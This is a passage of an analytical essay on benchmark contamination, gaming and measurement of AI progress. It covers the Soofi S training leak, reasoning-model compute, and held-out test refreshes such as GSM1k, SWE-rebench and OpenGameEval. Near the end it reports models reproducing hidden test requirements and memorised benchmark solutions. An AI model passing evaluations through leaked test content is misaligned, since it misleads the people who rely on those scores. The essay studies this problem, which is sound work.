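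In July 2026, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that they had trained Soofi S on reworded questions from GPQA, a fixed benchmark, including its hardest and most widely reported part, GPQA Diamond. They had deliberately included reworded questions from 25 benchmarks, which made up about 0.05% of the data for the last main stage of pretraining, but had meant to use only questions from the benchmarks' training sets. GPQA has no training set, but its publishers had put all the test questions in a file labelled "train", and the software that selected the training data relied on that label. That data also included German machine translations of the questions.

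The developers tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Some of the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond was probably real improvement, but nobody can tell how much without a second model trained on clean data. Reworded questions were spread thinly through the data, so they raised the score slowly, which was harder to spot than a sudden jump.

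Outsiders found the questions soon after release because the developers had published the practice data. The team withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model. On the corrected English average, Soofi S led Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 0.6 points. The team also promised to check which files really contain training questions, which would have prevented this error, and to screen future data for runs of words shared with its tests. This screening may miss reworded questions, as the filters tested on Olmo 3's data showed.

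### Has gaming grown?

Most known cases date from 2025 and 2026, but people have also been looking harder. Singh and colleagues tracked private variants for only three months. They suspected the practice was older because Google's models had twice taken first place on the arena within a week in November 2024, which would be hard without testing several versions at once. In May 2025, Arena reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models evaluated to date. Private testing was therefore common, but a single total can't show whether it was increasing. Arena's later rule about preliminary scores should have reduced inflation from lucky votes, so this form of gaming may have become less important.

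There is a better argument that opportunities have grown. Newer models face more agent tests, which leave a developer dozens of settings to adjust, whereas a multiple-choice test leaves few. There is also a hint that inflation rose on at least one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to Ganhotra, the top score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Memorised solutions could explain this, and OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation on this benchmark when it announced GPT-5.5. But the model could also have passed broken tasks because they accept wrong answers, or because a good programmer could guess their unstated requirements.

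A more direct test would compare each developer's launch score with the score from an independent tester that uses the same setup for every model, and check whether the gap grows with release date. None of these studies includes such a series. The result would also be hard to interpret. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own coding tool so that they would work best together, as Willison noted in a later post. An independent tester who used different tools would understate what that model can do, and the gap would grow even if nobody exaggerated. The comparison also wouldn't reveal training on test material, because that raises both scores.

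The evidence doesn't show that closed developers game benchmarks more than open-weight ones, whose models anyone can download. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the arena's data. Arena disputed an earlier version of the figures and put the open models' share at 40.9%, but this is close to the 38.6% implied by the published estimate. But Meta tested its 27 private variants before releasing an open-weight model. Outsiders can rerun open-weight models under their own conditions, and they were able to find the mistake in Soofi S because its practice data was public. A similar mistake at a closed company might never be found, so counting known cases would make open developers look worse. Gaming by open-weight developers matters particularly for estimates of catch-up progress, because these need training compute figures that closed companies often withhold.

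Developers can use private internal tests to limit gaming, and they have a reason to, because a company that misjudges its own models will release the wrong ones and spend its research budget badly. If a company chooses among variants with a private test and then runs the public benchmark once, the public score isn't inflated by picking the luckiest result on that benchmark. There is also some reason to think high scores reflect useful ability. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, is "pretty sure" that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond also do well on similar questions, though this was a judgement he gave in an interview.

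A company can have accurate private tests and still publish a flattering selection of results. It can also tune models to an internal test until that score is inflated too, and outsiders cannot check. When an internal test is used in a safety policy, as Anthropic's capability index is, the company may have a reason to prefer a low score, because a high one could bring stricter obligations.

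## The shift to reasoning models

When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, scores in mathematics, science and programming rose sharply. The rise came partly from new ability and partly from using far more computation on each answer, which training compute figures leave out. Many popular benchmarks also consist of the kinds of problem that reasoning training improves most, so their average can rise faster than models improve in general. All of this can happen without leaked questions or selective reporting, so a check for contamination or gaming would not detect it.

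### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training relies mainly on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or programming tasks with tests. In GRPO, a common version, the model attempts each problem several times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 therefore discarded problems the model already solved too often.

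The reward depends only on the final answer. But a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and a chance to correct a mistake by trying another route. Attempts that include these steps succeed more often, so training reinforces them and answers get longer. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average during this stage.

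Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores on two tests of complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points over the previous stage of training. One was ZebraLogic, so the copies of its puzzles in the reinforcement learning data may explain some of that gain. Long software tasks provide better evidence of new ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to complete some of these tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

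The gains vary a lot by subject. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on all the benchmarks it had. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others showed more than 5 points. Reasoning models were far ahead on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, but barely ahead on a test of creative writing and on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken.

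Automatic marking and developers' focus on mathematics and code probably explain most of this pattern, but not all of it. Reasoning models also led on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers. They scored higher than GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute.

### Better training or longer answers

Epoch AI also expressed the gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more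 training compute than their predecessors, so when performance is plotted against training compute, almost all of the gain looks like better methods.

A one-time gain of this size has a large effect on a trend estimated from a short record. If none of the models at the start had reasoning training and all the models at the end did, a tenfold gain would multiply the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress by 3.2 in a two-year record, or by 1.8 in a four-year record.

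Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to estimate how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers. It assumed that Anthropic had built the model from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sources seemed to contribute about equally. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers.

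Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, using the same data. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate what that model would have scored at the older model's length. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
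|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers to the MATH problems used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. In his follow-up essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but that most of the headline results cost 30 times as much per answer.

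These shares depend on which of the two changes is counted first. Ord counts the training first, then the longer answers. If the older model had instead been given 30 times as many tokens first, its score might hardly have changed, because it had not learned to use them. Nearly all of the 34-point gain on MATH would then be attributed to the training. The data don't show which order is right, because most of the gain requires both changes. They do show that a large share of the gain is unavailable to anyone who can't pay for long answers. They cover only one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed how the two models are related.

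A model may write longer answers because it is doing larger tasks, which also take people more time, rather than to compensate for weaker training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, the fraction stays the same and the extra tokens reflect more work done. If the fraction rises, the improvement depends on spending more relative to human cost, which can't continue for long before people become cheaper. Redwood Research suspected that most progress during 2025 was sustainable, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

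### Two Qwen models

Scher's post on catch-up progress, which MIRI also published, compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The comparison shows the trade-off between training and inference compute, and how hard that trade-off is to measure.

| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
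| Parameters used per token | 72 billion | about 3 billion |
| Tokens written to complete the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Cost of completing the index | $3.40 | about $38 |

The newer model used an eleventh of the older model's training compute and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, but it generated seven times as many tokens and cost eleven times as much to run. The older model's training compute is slightly higher here than the figure given earlier because it includes a 10% allowance for post-training.

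The base models, which had no reasoning training, performed about equally well on a different set of benchmarks. This is evidence against the idea that Alibaba only moved compute from training to answering. If the base models really were equal, the elevenfold saving in training compute came from pretraining, and reasoning training explains only why the finished model was better than its predecessor. That saving over seven and a half months corresponds to a factor of about 46 a year, although Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time.

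The other fact is that each token from the newer model takes much less arithmetic. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter used, which gives

2 × 72 billion × 8.5 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the older model

2 × 3 billion × 60 million ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the newer one

By this count, the newer model needed less than a third of the inference compute, despite its longer answers. The rule leaves out the extra work of attending to a long text, and the newer model still has to keep all 30 billion of its parameters in memory. But prices are an uncertain measure too. The $38 figure is based on a price of $0.60 per million tokens, and at Alibaba's own price of $2.40 the cost would be about $151. Scher also suspected that the newer model's tokens each cost providers less to generate than the older model's. The trade-off is clearer when a reasoning model has the same base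 as its predecessor. Each token then takes about the same arithmetic, so generating 30 times as many tokens takes about 30 times the computation.

Equal base models are also weaker evidence than they used to be. Developers now add large amounts of synthetic reasoning text in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in a podcast discussion that this brings a model about 80% of the way to its final reinforcement learning version, according to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远*. Comparing such a base model with its finished version therefore misses much of the effect the comparison is supposed to isolate.

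### Which scores rose at fixed compute

Mathematics also stands out in much larger samples of models. Besides testing for contamination on AIME 2025, *Prescriptive Scaling* by Zhang and colleagues estimates a "capability boundary", which is the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. The boundary represents what developers can achieve with good post-training, ignoring a few extreme results. Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to results from thousands of open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, one period at a time, and checked each curve against models from the next period. If the boundary has not moved, about 2% of the newer models should score above it.

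| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | stable |
| MuSR | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | 42% | stable |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | kept rising |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. On MATH Level 5, more newer models than expected exceeded the boundary. Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and again found the main exceptions in mathematics, where the boundary had risen mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute.

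Another analysis held the number of parameters constant. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MATH gain is more than three times the MMLU-Pro gain on the logit scale that capability indexes use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge still depends on model size, whereas small models can now get close to the best scores in mathematics.

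The increase on MMLU-Pro does not necessarily contradict its stable boundary, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained with different amounts of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 was, takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it would take 7.5 times as much. Some of the improvement in small models therefore comes from training them for longer.

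The scoring method may also explain the stable boundaries. Hugging Face's leaderboard scores BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. It does write a response on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The boundaries were stable on exactly the four benchmarks that don't allow written reasoning. In tests that let o1 write before answering, it scored far higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that the GPQA boundary would also have moved if the leaderboard had allowed this. The results are therefore good evidence that methods other than written reasoning did little to raise these four scores at fixed compute, but weak evidence that reasoning training helps only with mathematics.

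When gains are uneven, an index's rise depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them. Suppose reasoning training adds 30 points on mathematics and code and 5 points on everything else. An index with half its weight on mathematics and code rises by 17.5 points, and one with a fifth of its weight there rises by 10. Every score in both indexes could be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat either figure as the improvement in a typical use of AI. Epoch AI warned of this selection bias because benchmark tasks tend to have definite answers that are easy to check, which also makes them well suited to reasoning training. Scher noted a related problem with the Artificial Analysis index, which gives considerable weight to agent tasks that, two years earlier, hardly any developer was training for.

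### Whether reasoning is algorithmic progress

Scher and Shah's dispute over reasoning training is about which costs to count. Epoch AI's definition of software progress counts only training compute, which supports Scher's position. Shah wanted the measure to reflect everything people pay for a given benefit, including the cost of running the model to answer questions.

The total cost of using a model for n tasks is

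total cost = training cost + n × cost per task

Suppose an older model costs $1,000,000 to train and $1 per task, and an equally able newer one costs $100,000 to train and $10 per task. For 1,000 tasks, the newer model's total cost is about a ninth of the older one's. The totals are equal at 100,000 tasks, and at a million tasks the newer model costs about five times as much. Counting only training compute gives a tenfold improvement in all three cases.

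Scher was mainly concerned with who could obtain a dangerous ability. Someone with harmful intentions may need only a few successful answers, so leaving out inference costs does little harm for that question. As an example, Scher cited a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah accepted that inference costs would hardly matter if today's tasks were catastrophically dangerous, but thought models were still far from that point. Shah thought it was better to study tasks with economic value, where these costs do matter. A forecast of when AI will be cheaper than human labour has to include them.

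The cost of running a model to achieve a given result also falls after a new ability first appears. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, as Epoch AI reported in its reply to Ord. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total price fell only by a factor of about three. A trend in total cost would therefore show a smaller gain than a trend in training compute when reasoning models arrived, but could show a larger one afterwards, as developers taught models to reach the same answers with fewer tokens.

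### Correcting for inference compute

One fix is to compare scores at the same inference compute or the same cost per task. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, which gives newer models the full benefit of long answers without adjusting for the extra compute or cost. An equal token limit would be fairer in one respect, but the Qwen example shows that tokens from different models can require very different amounts of computation. A strict limit can also cut off a model before it reaches an answer, which makes newer models look worse than they are.

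It is better to test each model at several budgets and publish the whole curve. This matters more now because, as Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, some models keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. For these models, the highest setting a tester tries is not the limit of what they can do. Researchers could track scores at $1 and $100 per task as separate trends, and a difference between the slopes would show how much of the progress depends on high spending.

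Another fix is to fit separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, as Epoch AI has done for its capability index. The jump between the groups then can't steepen either line. But growth in inference compute among reasoning models can still inflate their slope. The groups also overlap, because the same trained model can sometimes run with reasoning on or off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning on and 41 with it off. As developers stop releasing leading models without reasoning, the non-reasoning trend will come to depend on small or cheap models.

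### Counting post-training compute

Leaving post-training out of training compute estimates made little difference while it used little compute. Ord estimated that at the start of the reasoning era, developers could increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold before it doubled total training compute. The Decoder reported that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as it had in o1 only four months earlier.

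According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvements came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thought o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1 instead. If SemiAnalysis is right, these models would all appear at the same point on the compute axis of a graph of pretraining compute. A reader would then attribute their entire improvement to better methods, including the part that came from using more compute for reinforcement learning.

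Counting only pretraining compute can overstate how much training compute has fallen. Suppose a model matches last year's best score with a sixteenth of the pretraining compute, but its developer used as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, while the older model had almost no post-training. Total training compute then fell by a factor of 8 instead of 16. If post-training had used three times as much compute as pretraining, the factor would be 4.

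There are two ways to do the counting. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the operations. For each token in the model's attempts, it counts one pass to write the token, another for a reference model to evaluate it, and a training step. A pass takes about 2 operations per parameter and a training step 6, so

reinforcement learning compute ≈ 10 × parameters × tokens written

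The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of models for "sovereign AI", follows the European Union's guidelines for general-purpose AI and multiplies the number of processors by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. The developers also counted the 32 processors that ran AI judges to score answers during reinforcement learning, and the formula above would have missed these.

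Estimating training compute from processor time requires assuming a share of peak speed, which can be much lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, processed about 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, or roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula. Yet its final stages of post-training occupied Nvidia H100 processors for about 97,000 hours, enough for around 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed. The processors did less than 2% of the arithmetic they were capable of, partly because writing long answers one token at a time uses them inefficiently. Assuming 40%, a plausible figure for pretraining, would overstate the number of operations more than twentyfold. Counting only the operations, however, would greatly understate the cost of the training.

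Those final stages added about 9% to the processor hours used for the model's base, which Morrison and colleagues define to include an earlier round of training on reasoning examples. Scher's assumption that post-training adds less than a tenth was therefore reasonable for a model like this one, released in late 2025. Reinforcement learning accounted for 17% of the whole project's processor hours, including experiments and failed runs.

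The leading companies now seem to divide their compute very differently. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67% of their compute in the first quarter of 2024 to an estimated 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. One reason is that practice tasks have become much longer. At Microsoft, a typical attempt took 7 minutes for a mathematics or science problem and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for a software engineering task. AI graders and the monitoring of models' reasoning also use compute.

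These shares can't be converted directly into training compute for a particular model because they cover whole companies, and much of the post-training share may be experiments rather than final runs. For Olmo 3, experiments accounted for more than 90% of the processor hours spent on reinforcement learning but only 68.5% of those spent on pretraining, so comparing company-wide totals would exaggerate how much post-training goes into a finished model. Still, according to these estimates, post-training received about eight times as much compute as pretraining by the end of 2026. An efficiency trend that counts only pretraining could therefore be wrong by a large and growing factor, and correcting it would require per-model figures that the companies have not published.

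## Replacing old questions with new or private ones

Researchers can use a held-out refresh to find out how much familiar questions inflate scores. They make a new or private set of questions that matches an old benchmark but that models cannot have trained on, then test models on both sets. If a model does much worse on the new set, its old score may be partly due to having seen the old questions. For a trend, the size of this drop matters less than whether it changes with model release date, so researchers have to test old models as well as new ones.

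### The two-by-two comparison

The smallest version needs two models and two sets of questions. The scores here are invented.

| | Old questions | New questions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Newer model | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Gain (points) | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The newer model is 20 points better on the old questions but only 15 points better on the new ones, so 5 points of the apparent gain are suspect. If the models came out two years apart, the estimated rate of progress falls from 10 points a year to 7.5. With more models, researchers can plot each model's drop against its release date, fit a line, and subtract its slope from the original trend.

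The older model's 2-point drop doesn't prove that it had seen any questions, because the new set may simply be harder. If the new set is d points harder for everyone, then

drop = inflation on the old questions + d

Subtracting the older model's drop from the newer model's cancels d and leaves the growth in inflation, so the new questions don't have to be exactly as hard as the old ones.

A single drop is much less informative. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. The 28 models tested scored 3.8 points lower on average on the public questions, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The public questions may be harder, and that difference could hide a small leak. If later models closed or reversed the gap, a leak would be a plausible reason.

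Comparing two models' drops cancels out a change in difficulty only if the change lowers both scores by the same number of points. Suppose neither model has seen any of the questions, and the new set is harder by 0.4 units on the logit scale, which underlies the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use. An older model that scored 50% on the old set falls to 40%, but a newer one that scored 90% falls only to 86%. The comparison would show inflation shrinking by about 6 points, although there was none. Comparing the drops on the logit scale corrects this. In the first example, a change in difficulty that takes the older model from 60% to 58% would take the newer one from 80% to 78.6%, so 5.6 points of the newer model's drop may reflect inflation, rather than 5.

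Rescaling the scores doesn't help if the new questions are of a different kind from the old ones. For example, if the new questions are longer and newer models handle long texts better, the newer models' scores will drop less for reasons unrelated to leaks.

The comparison also needs many questions. With 1,000 in each set, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 to 2.9 points, depending on how often the two models solve the same questions. With 100 in each set, the standard error is 5 to 9 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point difference.

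### Earlier uses in schools and image recognition

Education researchers have long made this kind of check. When American states began to reward or punish schools for their test results, researchers compared gains on the state tests with gains on an audit test, which covers similar material but has no consequences for the school. In Kentucky in the 1990s, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that mathematics scores had risen roughly four times as much on the state's test as on the federal audit test. The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, so some of the difference may have been real learning that the audit test did not measure.

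Image recognition gave a more reassuring result. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had used for most of a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same, and models with higher scores on the old images tended to drop slightly less. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning to the same test.

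The two-by-two comparison implies that the ImageNet trend was sound, even though every classifier scored lower on the new images. The same may not be true of trends for language models, because they learn from web text that may contain the test. The image classifiers learned mainly from a fixed training set that was separate from the test.

### GSM1k

The best-known refresh for language models is GSM1k, from 2024. Researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new school-level word problems without help from language models. They matched the new set to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. *NitiBench+* (2026) summarises the result as several model families doing up to 13 percent worse on the private set. A later version of the GSM1k study put the largest drop at 8 points. The leading models of the time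 showed little sign of a drop.

The GSM1k study showed that some developers' scores on GSM8K were inflated, but it mainly compared model families and did not estimate how inflation changed with release date. It also could not detect most of the inflation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on GSM8K, because practice on school-level word problems raises scores on both sets.

The leaks may have become worse since then, at least for some developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K this way, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

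The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, from first place to last, while DeepSeek fell by only 1.5 points. ERNIE's 16.6-point loss overstates the effect of the detected leaks, because the model could probably have solved many of those questions without having seen them. Its GSM8K score, for example, fell from 91% to 17%, surely below its real ability at school mathematics. Testing it on a twin such as GSM1k would give a better estimate. Leaks also differ so much between models of about the same age that comparing one old model with one new one could mostly reflect who made them.

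### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

New questions can also leak into training data once they are public. *NitiBench+*, which tests knowledge of Thai law, divides its 1,670 questions into a public part, a private test and a reserve of 672 that will replace the private test if that test leaks. A model that does much better on the public part than on the private test has probably trained on the public questions.

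Other benchmarks add questions continually. LiveBench frequently updates its questions from recent sources and marks the answers automatically. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench showed that some models' scores fell sharply on problems from after that date. Scores on LiveCodeBench are now close to the maximum. In a list from mid-2026, Artificial Analysis reported 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the next two models were within about two points of it.

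Sorting by date has weaknesses. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* estimates where models' knowledge ends by asking about events from different years, and its estimates often differ from developers' stated cut-offs by months or even years. A model's release date is therefore a safer dividing line, as long as the developer doesn't update the model afterwards. Scores around the cut-off can also mislead. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that after a language model rewrote LiveCodeBench's problems, the same models' scores no longer fell after the cut-off. The absence of a fall is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test problems.

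*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real software bugs, using an automated system that collects recently fixed bugs from GitHub and turns them into tasks. The researchers run every model five times per task with the same simple tools and instructions, and mark results as possibly contaminated if the task is older than the model. They also tested seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. Two developers had both an older and a newer model in this sample, so for each of them we can compare how the two models did on the older and the fresh tasks.

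| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek's update gained 4.5 points on the old benchmark but lost 0.6 on the fresh tasks, so its whole apparent gain is suspect. Meta's newer model lost 2.1 points on the old benchmark and gained 1.0 on the fresh tasks. On the logit scale, the drop from the old benchmark to the fresh tasks grew by 0.23 for DeepSeek and shrank by 0.25 for Meta, so the average change was close to zero. Neither result is precise. The published percentages imply that there were only about 105 fresh tasks, and the reported margins of error cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

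### Keeping a changing test comparable

New questions protect against old leaks, but they make it harder to compare scores from different months. The table shows SWE-rebench results for five models that appear in both the January and February 2026 updates, as reported in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* and an earlier AI-Radar article.

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change (points) |
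|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |

The same models gained an average of 15 points in a month. Easier tasks may partly explain the gain, but AI Productivity reports that the February update also removed an 80-step limit on tasks and took worked demonstrations out of the instructions. These changes could have affected some models more than others.

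Testing the same models on both versions makes it possible to correct for such a shift. GPT-5.4 (medium) scored 62.8% in February, above January's best result of 52.9%. Subtracting the average shift of 15 points puts it at about 47% on January's scale, slightly below GPT-5.2. Repeated questions can serve the same purpose, as anchor questions do in tests for people, but they can leak while they remain in use. Retesting the same models avoids that problem, provided their developers keep them available and unchanged.

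The correction is rough because a score near 50% on only 48 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of tasks alone. Combining several months of tasks would reduce this error. Nebius, the company behind SWE-rebench, now lists 860 tasks in monthly groups. A researcher could run one old and one new model on all of them with the same setup and check whether each model's score falls on tasks published after its release.

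### Nine pairs of models on OpenGameEval

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison to test whether contamination grows from one generation of models to the next. In their benchmark, models program online games using a tool called Roblox Studio. One task is to make every light in a school start out switched on. They ran 13 models on 84 tasks, with 16 attempts each.

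They had published 46 of these tasks in October 2025 without solutions, and the other 38 in April 2026 with solutions. For each model, they subtracted the average score on the April tasks from the average on the October tasks. They then measured how this gap changed from the older to the newer model in each of nine pairs, and averaged the changes within each model family.

| Family | Change in the gap (points) |
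|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GPT | +2.9 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |
| Mean | −1.0 |

A negative change means that newer models gained more on the tasks with published solutions. The change was negative for two families and positive for two, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from −6.9 to +5.0, so there is no clear difference. The researchers note that the test cannot detect contamination that both generations share.

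The interval is too wide to rule out a meaningful bias. Claude, GPT and GLM models each gained about 6 points on the whole benchmark from their older to their newer version, and the interval includes shifts nearly that large.

The two sets also differ in ways that could hide a leak. The October tasks had been public for six months longer, so newer models had more chance to train on their wording and tests, while the April tasks had public solutions. If newer models benefited from both, the effects would partly cancel. The solutions went online on 14 April 2026 and the evaluation ran from May to July, so developers had probably collected the training data for many of these models before the solutions appeared. Repeating the evaluation with models from late 2026 would be more informative.

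An average over model families can also hide a sharp change within one family. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two versions of Kimi, a Chinese model, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. An AI judge looked for cases where the model stated a rule from the hidden tests that it could not have learned from the instructions or from its work on the task. The judge found such cases in 1 task for Kimi K3 and in 9 for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

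In one of the study's examples, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests for a music task checked, though the instructions had not mentioned any. Some of these rules could be good guesses, since a model that knows choral music will know typical vocal ranges. The count also doesn't measure how many points the newer model gained, but it is still some of the more direct evidence that contamination can increase from one version of a model to the next.

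### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented attempt to replace a major benchmark concerns SWE-bench. In the original 2023 version, a model must fix a real bug from a written description, and the fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had experienced engineers check 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. In August 2024, it released SWE-bench Verified, which consists of the 500 tasks that passed this check.

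The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

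The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required a detail the description didn't mention. One task asks for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. For example, one repair in a mathematics library had fixed three problems, and the task describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

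OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

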